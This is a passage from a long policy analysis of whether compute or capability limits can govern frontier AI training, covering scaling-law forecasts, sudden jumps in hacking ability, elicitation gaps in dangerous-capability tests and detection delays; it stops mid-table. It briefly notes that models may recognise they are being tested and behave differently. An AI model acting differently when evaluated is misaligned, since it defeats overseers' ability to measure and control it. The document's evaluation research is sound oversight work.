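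OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o or said how much compute it used, so the 10% figure is a careful guess. The comparison also combines two changes, because OpenAI trained o1 to reason and o1 then spent much more computing time on each question. Epoch AI's other example separates them a little better, because the Chinese company DeepSeek published more about its training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a hard school mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. That training took about a fifth as much compute as the model's pre-training.

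A compute limit mostly misses such gains, as in the invented company's weeks of reinforcement learning. But they are easier to police than a jump from building a larger model. A developer can pause reinforcement learning at any point and test the result, and DeepSeek could in principle have done so at each of those 8,000 steps. The only intermediate steps between one pre-trained model and another ten times its size are the larger model's training checkpoints, which show little practical skill until they have had some post-training.

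A model can keep improving after a company has announced it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports tests of a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which had the same name as the earlier version. The newer checkpoint finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, of an industrial system, in three of ten attempts, while the earlier version had failed every time. Scores on these simulations kept rising with more thinking time, up to the largest budget AISI allowed, 100 million tokens per attempt.

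### Steady averages

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that more than a decade of evidence supported AI's scaling laws, which predict steady gains in general ability from more compute. In the same essay, he wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Both can be true because average ability across many tasks has risen fairly steadily while a particular skill has risen sharply.

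METR measures the first kind of progress with a "time horizon". It times human experts on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days over the long run and every 131 days since 2023.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen linearly since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Progress sped up around the time those models arrived. Epoch AI found that growth in the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% that October. It also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

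Progress has recently sped up again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year before, and the earlier trend of 14 points a year predicted that the best model would reach about 168. The extra six points equal roughly five months of progress at that rate, which is large for a forecaster but small compared with a margin of 18 months.

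Steady trends can still mislead anyone who uses them to place a threshold:

- Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within two months METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, conceded that the forecast already looked much too low. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was itself very loose, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that the model could not do.
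- Equal multiples are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.
- Human times vary. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time barely moves under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 131 days, that is about five months of progress.

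By late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The trend is therefore least certain for the latest models, where a regulator most needs to know it.

### A sudden skill

AISI applies METR's method to hacking tasks but requires 80% reliability instead of 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of an even faster trend. On METR's general software tasks, AISI calculated that including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months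 to 4.0. AISI's hacking estimate is imprecise at this level because it had only six tasks that took humans eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time.

The apparent size of the jump depends on what the tester counts. The figures below come from AISI, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic's security testers.

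| What the testers counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Average steps completed in AISI's 32-step attack | 16 | 22 |
| Crashes at the two mildest of five severity levels, in about 7,000 tries | roughly 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete attempts at AISI's attack | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Crashes at the most severe level, full control of the program | 0 | 10 |
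| Working exploits for a set of known Firefox flaws | 2 in several hundred tries | 181 |

The first three rows measure parts of the job, and their increases range from a quarter to a little more than a doubling, while the last three measure the finished job and rise from zero or nearly zero. This is the pattern the 50-step calculation would suggest. Anthropic's testers found more direct signs of it when they examined a few of the attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. It seemed to identify the same two Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview relied on, but it could not turn them into a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had been most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to join separate pieces into complete attacks.

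So the case fits Schaeffer's account of why scores jump, but it also shows why that account should only partly reassure a regulator. The leap looks somewhat smaller when compared with other new models. Anthropic later found that its publicly available models could also build exploits when their safeguards were off, though fewer than Mythos Preview could.

### Whether Anthropic saw it coming

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. AISI sees the same pattern across the industry, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A company could therefore cross a hacking threshold while trying only to make its model better at programming.

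In March, a month before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The sentence described an existing model and was not a forecast of what later models could do. Anthropic staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24. In its account of the Firefox work, Anthropic also called it concerning that Opus 4.6 could produce even a crude exploit in a few cases, so the company had noticed the first signs of the skill.

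Anthropic had also noticed during training that Mythos Preview was likely to be a very strong model in general. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. But Anthropic says it found the leap in hacking ability in testing, and Carlini and colleagues describe results from the month before April 7. Staff therefore apparently had the model before anyone had fully measured how well it could hack. Anthropic seems to have foreseen that hacking ability would rise, but not how much or when.

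Anthropic also misjudged how soon other companies would catch up. It expected them to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Within weeks, GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack and beaten Mythos Preview on a range of smaller hacking tasks.

Anthropic also used a broader measure, its own version of Epoch AI's index. On that index, its models improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, depending on where the company placed the start of the new trend. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to particular advances by its human researchers but admits that it cannot substantiate this publicly. If that is right, the leap came from better methods at least as much as from a larger training run, and a chart of capability against raw compute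 could not have predicted it.

Anthropic says its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from the requirements of its written policy, so a law that copied the policy would not have forced the company to withhold the model.

### What would settle the question

Released models differ in size, data, post-training and thinking time all at once, so a chart of releases cannot show which of these caused a jump. A proper experiment would change one at a time. To test size, a developer would train a series of models by the same recipe, each perhaps twice the size of the last, with the same post-training and thinking budget, and repeat the smaller runs with different random starting points. Testers would then set each model a long, dangerous task in a sealed environment and record both the finished attempts and the success rate at every step. They would need about 600 attempts to have a 95%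 chance of seeing even one success from a model that finishes the task 0.5% of the time.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, lists four checks for a claimed jump in capability. For hacking, the jump should still appear when testers score partial progress, when they look at groups of tasks separately, and when they reword the instructions. Researchers should also find a change inside the model that accounts for the jump. They have applied all four checks to hardly any published case of a dangerous ability.

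The experiment should also include a forecast. Outsiders would see the results for every model but the largest, predict how the largest will do, and publish the prediction before anyone tests that model. If such forecasts were usually close, even a sharp jump in finished attacks would be predictable, and a regulator could set a margin from the step scores. Whether small runs can support such forecasts is a separate question.

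Anthropic could run a cheaper test now, because it saves snapshots of its models during training and already has the Firefox test. It could run the Firefox test on a sequence of Mythos Preview's snapshots, give the same brief post-training to each snapshot that needs it, and let an outside group check the results. That would show whether the success rate rose gradually over weeks or sharply within days, and whether it rose during pre-training or reinforcement learning. OpenAI could do the same with Astra. If the skill grew over several testing intervals, a fortyfold margin with frequent tests could catch the next such skill. If it appeared within a single interval, testing at every fourfold increase in compute would be too infrequent, and the rule would need either tests every few days during reinforcement learning or a much larger safety margin.

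## Can small training runs predict what a large one will do?

Developers already try to forecast the results of large training runs, because a failed run is very expensive. They train a series of small models with the same recipe, each using perhaps ten times as much compute as the one before, and score every model. Then they fit a curve to the scores and extend it to the size of the planned run. A ban on runs that will probably cross a capability threshold would make this procedure a legal requirement, applied to dangerous abilities instead of commercial ones.

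Small training runs predict a large run's training loss, its error at predicting text, very well. They are less reliable for specific abilities such as hacking, which a capability rule depends on forecasting.

### From loss to ability

Loss falls along a simple curve as compute C grows:

loss ≈ c / C^γ + h

The developer estimates the constants c, γ and h from the small runs. No amount of compute takes the loss below h, and each tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the loss and h. The curve holds over many orders of magnitude of compute, so a few small runs are enough to fit it.

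OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the best-known demonstration. The company fitted a curve of loss against compute to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Before training finished, OpenAI also recorded a forecast of GPT-4's ability to write short programs, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, which can show improvement even when a small model solves a problem only once in a thousand tries. The forecast was accurate, but it excluded the 15 hardest of the 164 problems, which would have been the most useful to a regulator looking for new abilities.

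The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a task on which extrapolating from smaller models would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise when a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on it as they grew, so extrapolation would have predicted a very low score for GPT-4, which instead reversed the trend.

Knowing a large run's loss in advance is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models that reach the same loss tend to have similar abilities even if their sizes and designs differ, provided their training data has the same mix. But the link between loss and a given ability is not always predictable, and an ability can get worse as the loss improves.

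### An invented forecast

Suppose a law forbids any model that scores 60% or more on a hacking test, and a company wants to train at 10²⁷ FLOP. It first trains three small models, which score 5%, 10% and 19%. A straight line through the scores would eventually pass 100%, so forecasters usually convert each score s to its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), and fit the line to those.

| Compute (FLOP) | Score | Log-odds | If the slope stays at 0.75 | If it steepens to 1.0 |
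|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 5% (measured) | −2.94 | | |
| 10²⁴ | 10% (measured) | −2.20 | | |
| 10²⁵ | 19% (measured) | −1.45 | | |
| 10²⁶ | | | 33% | 39% |
| 10²⁷ | | | 51% | 63% |

Each tenfold increase in compute has added about 0.75 to the log-odds. If that continues, the large model will score about 51% and the run will be legal. If the slope rises to 1.0 after the last small run, the model will score about 63% and the company will have built an illegal model. The three measured scores fit both cases equally well.

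The measurements are also uncertain. If the test has 100 questions, the smallest model got five right, and it could easily have got three or seven by chance. Refitting the line with three gives a forecast of 66% at 10²⁷ FLOP, and with seven it gives 41%, so a difference of two questions on the smallest model can determine whether the company may train the large one.

The company could improve the forecast by lengthening the test and adding a fourth model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The first three models together used about 1% of the planned run's compute, and the fourth would use another 10%. The fourth model's score would be near 33% or near 39%, depending on which line is right. The company could not reliably tell those scores apart with 100 questions, but it could with 1,000.

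### Why the lines bend

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed most apparent jumps in ability to scoring methods. A year later, they and a larger team published *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which followed individual questions from twelve multiple-choice tests through five families of models. They first measured the probability that a model gives to the text of the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On one science test, this probability rose closely with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared only the probabilities of the listed options, the share fell to about 40%, and it fell again when they marked each answer right or wrong.

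Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from small training runs because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 2% and a tempting wrong answer 1%, and so answer correctly. A larger model might give them 6% and 7%, and so answer incorrectly even though it is three times as likely to write the right answer. A forecaster would therefore have to predict how the probability of every tempting wrong answer changes with scale. A similar problem probably arises in cyberattacks, which have no fixed list of options but still require the model to prefer the right action to plausible wrong ones at each step.

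Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined an earlier study of 46 common tests to see how often forecasting from loss would work. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend. They also compared ten tests used by two research groups. Three showed different patterns in the two studies, even though the groups had trained some models on the same data. On one test of common sense, scores rose cleanly in one study and went up and down in the other. The groups had formatted the questions differently, and one had offered fewer answer choices.

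Lourie and his co-authors conclude that developers must check each task in their own setting before trusting a forecast. A regulator therefore can't approve one forecasting formula and apply it to every company. Lourie's team used small models and harmless tests, so the 39% success rate may be too high or too low for dangerous abilities.

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to training compute, without using the loss, and reports accurate predictions. A month later, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still described reliably predicting task performance as a challenge. Post-training makes prediction harder because it can give models with similar compute very different abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses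 this by estimating the upper edge of what models achieve at each level of compute. This suits a capability rule better than an average does, since the rule must allow for the best post-training anyone might apply.

### Predicting a hard test from easy ones

Another approach uses models that other people have already trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores on common tests for 77 public models from 21 families. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in those scores. One number represented general ability, and the others mostly represented reasoning and programming. The log-odds of success on a new, harder task was a linear function of these three numbers.

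Ruan and his co-authors fitted forecasting formulas to 47 models trained with up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and used them to predict the performance of 30 larger ones. The method did well even on tasks that other researchers had called emergent. It did far better than forecasts from compute alone, because model families differ so much in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. It also predicted GPT-4's score on tests of autonomous work from the results of weaker models. Ruan's team published the formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts held up when the team checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest open ones.

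A regulator could not use this method by itself to approve a run that has not begun, because the large model has to take the easy tests first. Testers could use it to decide which finished models or checkpoints need weeks of hacking tests. Within a single model family, general ability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, so a developer could forecast general ability from compute, then forecast the dangerous skill from general ability. The developer would have to re-estimate the relationship between compute and general ability after each change to the training recipe.

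### When every small model scores zero

If every small model fails every attempt, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, but they can look for a precursor, an easier skill that should appear before the dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that nobody can guarantee this order. The precursor might appear only shortly before the dangerous ability, or at the same time.

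Forecasters can also measure very small chances of success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model that behaves well in a test of a thousand requests will do something harmful when it receives millions. For each request, they estimated the chance, however small, that the model produces the harmful output. If p is the highest chance among n requests, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

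For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 0.005% chance of getting the model to give instructions for a poison gas, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.03% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p has fallen from about 10 to about 8, a factor of 0.8. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 100,000 would have about a 0.6% chance. This estimate doesn't require testing 100,000 requests.

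Jones and his co-authors tested this kind of forecast on Claude models, using requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, 72% came that close, and about a third were too low. They assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests, which would not hold for attackers who adapt to the model.

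This method predicts what a finished model will do with more use, but a ban on training depends on predicting what a bigger model will do. Testers could combine the two kinds of prediction if they could measure small models' chances of completing an attack at levels as low as one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They could then extend the trend to larger models long before any model succeeded in an ordinary test. OpenAI's programming forecast relied on the same idea. Long attacks would be expensive to test this way, because testers would have to run each one many thousands of times.

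### Forecasting reinforcement learning

The invented company of the earlier sections crossed its threshold during reinforcement learning, so forecasts have to cover that stage too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate R with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between R₀ and A, and B sets the steepness. The pass rate rises slowly at first, then faster, then levels off.

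A forecaster who sees only the slow start of a curve cannot tell where its ceiling is. For example, suppose two curves start from zero with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 40% and a midpoint at 10 units of compute, and the second has a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint at 21 units. After one unit, models on both curves pass the test 3.6% of the time. After two units, they pass 6.7% and 7.0% of the time, a difference that only a very long test would detect. After 100 units, the first passes 36% of the time and the second 66%.

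Published forecasts of this stage in language models extend only a little beyond the data they were fitted to. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with 63 models. Curves fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model, about 2.3 times as large, would learn. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits a 14-billion-parameter model's scores over 200 training steps and extends the curves to step 350.

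Longer forecasts have worked in a simpler setting. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for agents that learned two video games from scratch, at up to 100 times more compute. It also reports that a rating based on comparisons between agents was much easier to forecast than the raw game score.

Even a forecast that is reliable only for the next half of a run can help testers decide when to test again, but it isn't enough for a government to decide whether to permit the run at all.

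### How past forecasts turned out

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models by hiding the newer models and predicting their scores on six general tests. For the best models, the typical error was 12 percentage points when predicting directly from training compute, and 8 points when using release date to estimate general ability and then predicting scores from that. Release date probably does better because it reflects improvements in method as well as growth in compute, which is a problem for a law that would forecast from compute. Some of the forecasts covered periods as short as two months.

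They then predicted the scores the best models would reach by January 2026 on three tests of practical skill. Around the start of 2025, 421 volunteers had answered a survey about the same tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the outcomes.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Pimpale and colleagues' forecast | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
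|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Pimpale and colleagues assumed in their first two forecasts that people work hard to get good results from the models. In the third they assumed little effort, because they had no better data, and that forecast was far off. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, and warned that progress might therefore be faster than they forecast.

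The volunteers forecast scores well on two of the three tests, but both groups underestimated scores on Cybench, the hacking test, by 16 and 20 points. Of the three tests, Cybench comes closest to measuring an ability that a pause would forbid. If a law had forbidden any model from scoring 75% on it by the end of 2025, models that reached that score would have been cleared under both forecasts.

The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models under its 2023 policy. The median volunteer gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Volunteers expected the rises in cybersecurity and in models' ability to act alone, giving them 60% and 65%. These forecasts were reasonable, but a government that banned training only when a crossing was more likely than not would have allowed the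 crossing in chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Experts have made larger errors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 skilled general forecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached that level by April 2025.

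Forecasts of practical harm have instead been too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters about a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI help would complete all three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, slightly fewer than the 6.6% of those with just the internet. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. Similarly, the AI Futures Project found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had sped up software research less than the group expected.

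Models reached some test scores years before experts expected, but gave novices less practical help than forecast. If a law relied on such forecasts, a threshold based on test scores would let through models it meant to stop, while one based on success in a laboratory would stop harmless models.

### What error a ban could tolerate

The invented hacking forecast can illustrate the effect of a given error. Suppose the limit is still 60%, the slope of 0.75 is the best guess, and forecasts typically miss by 10 points in either direction, with errors that follow a bell curve. That error size is close to what Pimpale and colleagues found, though it is optimistic for a forecast that reaches a hundred times beyond the last small run.

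| Chance of crossing that the law accepts | Highest forecast it can allow | Largest run it can allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 60% | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 in 5 | 52% | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 in 20 | 44% | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

A government that accepts less risk must set a lower limit on training runs, as in the earlier example of a ban triggered by a forecast, but more accurate forecasts let it set a higher one. If it accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance that a run reaches the dangerous capability level, it could allow about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with a typical forecast error of 5 points, more than four times what it could allow with an error of 10 points. Developers therefore have good reason to pay for larger test models and longer tests, which can make forecasts more accurate.

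The two kinds of forecasting error harm different people. If the forecast is too low, the company loses the money it spent on a run it may not use, and the public is exposed to a forbidden model until somebody finds out what it can do. If the forecast is too high, the company loses the model and its customers lose any benefit it would have brought. A rival with the same prospects may be allowed to go ahead because its small runs happened to produce a lower forecast.

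When a regulator blocks a training run because of a forecast, nobody learns what the model would have scored. Officials will therefore find out when a forecast was too low, but almost never when it was too high. Over time that would push them towards stricter limits than the evidence supports. It would also slow the improvement of the forecasts, since forecasters could learn only from the runs that went ahead.

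Approving runs in steps would help with both problems. The company in the example would get permission for 10²⁶ FLOP, publish its forecast, train the model and let outsiders evaluate it. How wrong the forecast was would then inform the decision on the next tenfold step. The company would pay for an extra model and lose some months, and the government would have a record of how far off forecasts of this ability tend to be. Until such a record exists for hacking or biology, forecasts are more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding whether to forbid it.

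## Do tests show everything a model can do?

Once a company has trained a model, testers can examine its abilities directly instead of forecasting them. A model that breaks into a well-defended system during a test has that ability, but one that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or a badly worded prompt.

A company that wants to continue under a capability rule must show that its model can't do the forbidden thing, so it has to rely on failed tests, which are easy to misread. When the first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed the simulated attack on an industrial system, AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, since it had got stuck in the ordinary IT systems along the way. A newer checkpoint later finished the attack. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about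 AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a test set-up unless it comes with an account of how testers tried to draw those abilities out.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a hidden ability. A regulator needs to know how large testing errors tend to be, and researchers have measured some of them.

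### How much computing time the model gets

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task. Until late 2025 the cap made little difference in hacking tests, because models lost track of what they were doing long before they reached it. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study done with the security company Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

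The number of tokens a model may use in a test can greatly change the result. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a human expert about two hours when AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when it allowed 50 million. A law against models that can do eight hours of expert hacking would therefore ban these models only if they were tested at the higher limit. At AISI's earlier estimate that task length doubles every 4.7 months, the sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress.

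Abilities other than hacking respond differently to a larger budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much more than the usual budget on five tests outside hacking.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 12 points |
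| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 12 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1 point |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains have error ranges almost as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gains don't prove that a model has reached its limit. On HealthBench, letting models submit more answers and counting the best one added 14 points, although extra tokens alone had added almost nothing. Multiple attempts matter most when users can tell which answer worked, as a hacker usually can.

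McFadyen and colleagues suggest that testers could get better evidence that a model can't do a task by raising the token budget until its score stops rising. On AISI's 32-step network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, and the researchers think it had reached the limit of its ability. But on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are only minimums.

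Larger token budgets are affordable for short tasks but much less so for long ones. At the 50 million cap, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of its 71 shorter tasks would cost around $3,600. But AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a human would take, and that week-long tasks need billions. AISI's most expensive runs cost just under $60, so a run of a billion tokens, 20 times the cap, might cost up to $1,200. At that price, the 600 attempts that testers need to be fairly sure of catching a 0.5% success rate would cost about $700,000 for a single task. A frontier developer could pay that, but a small public agency might struggle to pay it for dozens of tasks and every new model.

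### What people add after the test

A test result also goes out of date, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures these improvements in terms of training compute. If a model trained with compute C scores, after improvement, as well as an unimproved model trained with a larger amount C′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

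Most of the techniques studied improved performance as much as training with more than five times the compute would have, and for many the figure was above 20. Teaching a model to use a web browser was equivalent to more than 13 times the training compute on a question-answering test. Showing a model a few solved examples was equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute on one set of language tests, and it required no training. When a technique did need fine-tuning, it usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. People who could never afford to train a frontier model can therefore make one more capable.

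Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results, ran no experiments, and did not know how much the techniques would improve a model in combination. The gains also tend to be narrow. Training a model on examples of people following instructions improved its scores on instruction-following tests as much as using over 3,900 times the training compute would have, but did not improve its scores on many other language tests.

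Developers now build many of these techniques into their models, so a test of a current model already includes much of what the 2023 figures describe. Newer estimates suggest that large gains remain possible. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) writes that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts, though this hundredfold figure is an illustration, not a measurement. If effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, the 13-month gain in AISI's hacking results is roughly equivalent to a 15-fold increase in effective compute, which is within the range that Davidson and colleagues found. That gain came from a larger budget alone, without fine-tuning the model to hack.

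Testers can make some of the improvements before they test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several methods, including giving models tools, making small changes to their weights, and testing "helpful-only" versions, which developers have not trained to refuse dangerous requests. None of these is a complete fix. A helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic tested on biology in 2026 still refused or did badly on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic also suspected that this version reasoned somewhat worse than the finished model, and said this modestly reduced its confidence in the results.

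METR found that seven of twelve company policies commit to full elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's strongest performance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy under which the company runs preliminary tests and tries prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools only if those tests "cannot rule out" a hazardous ability. A model that looks weak in the preliminary tests would therefore skip the methods that might reveal the ability. The reviewers gave the company half marks because it had not shown that its efforts would match those of a real attacker.

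### Quizzes and worn-out tests

Passing a test proves only that the model can do the task in that test. In hacking, the task can be very close to a real attack. In biology it usually can't, because studies of real weapons development are rare and expensive and face legal and ethical limits (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Testers use substitutes instead, and the report says it is unclear whether these overstate or understate the risk.

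Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology quiz on which human experts average 0.22, but biology experts who worked with it on weapons scenarios gave its help a median rating of two out of four, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Of three chemistry experts, two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. Anthropic also plans to retire a test in which models design DNA that must get past commercial screening. The test's marking scheme can pass a design that would not work and reject one that might. A threshold set at expert level on the quiz would have forbidden Mythos 5.1 and its recent predecessors, regardless of how much they could help someone build a weapon.

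A test can also become too easy to show how capable a model is. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so well on the longest of AISI's narrow hacking tasks that AISI could not have calculated reliable time horizons for them if it had used a larger token budget. When a model passes every task, a regulator can't tell from the result whether its ability is just above the level of the hardest task or far beyond it.

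Saturation matters most for thresholds that lie above the hardest available test. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies if a model can replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress. Recent models beat the best human scores on many of its automated research tests, so the company did not run them for Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on the views of staff who had worked with the model, and on internal measures of the pace of research. The staff thought the model was not close to replacing them, and the measures showed no sustained doubling in pace. Many of those measures are confidential, so outsiders cannot check this judgement as they could a test score. In his commentary on the November model's report, Zvi Mowshowitz headed his discussion of the same threshold "We Are Being Gaslit Here" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and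 Mythos 5.2*).

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this may happen more often than the company believes.

### How late the tests find out

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the delay that weak testing causes. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10, set the threshold at 5, and assume that the best AI system gains one point with each step of progress. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has demonstrated, so it can fall below the truth but never above it. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that testers have still not noticed a crossing is

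P(missed) = e^(−kd)

where d is how far past the threshold the best system has gone, and k is the sensitivity of the tests. The two cases that Bova and colleagues compare correspond to k = 2 and k = 0.5. When a system is one point past the threshold, the sensitive tests have missed it 14% of the time and the weaker ones 61% of the time.

They then suppose that testers run out of money or ideas just past the threshold, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6.

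| | Sensitive tests (k = 2) | Weaker tests (k = 0.5) |
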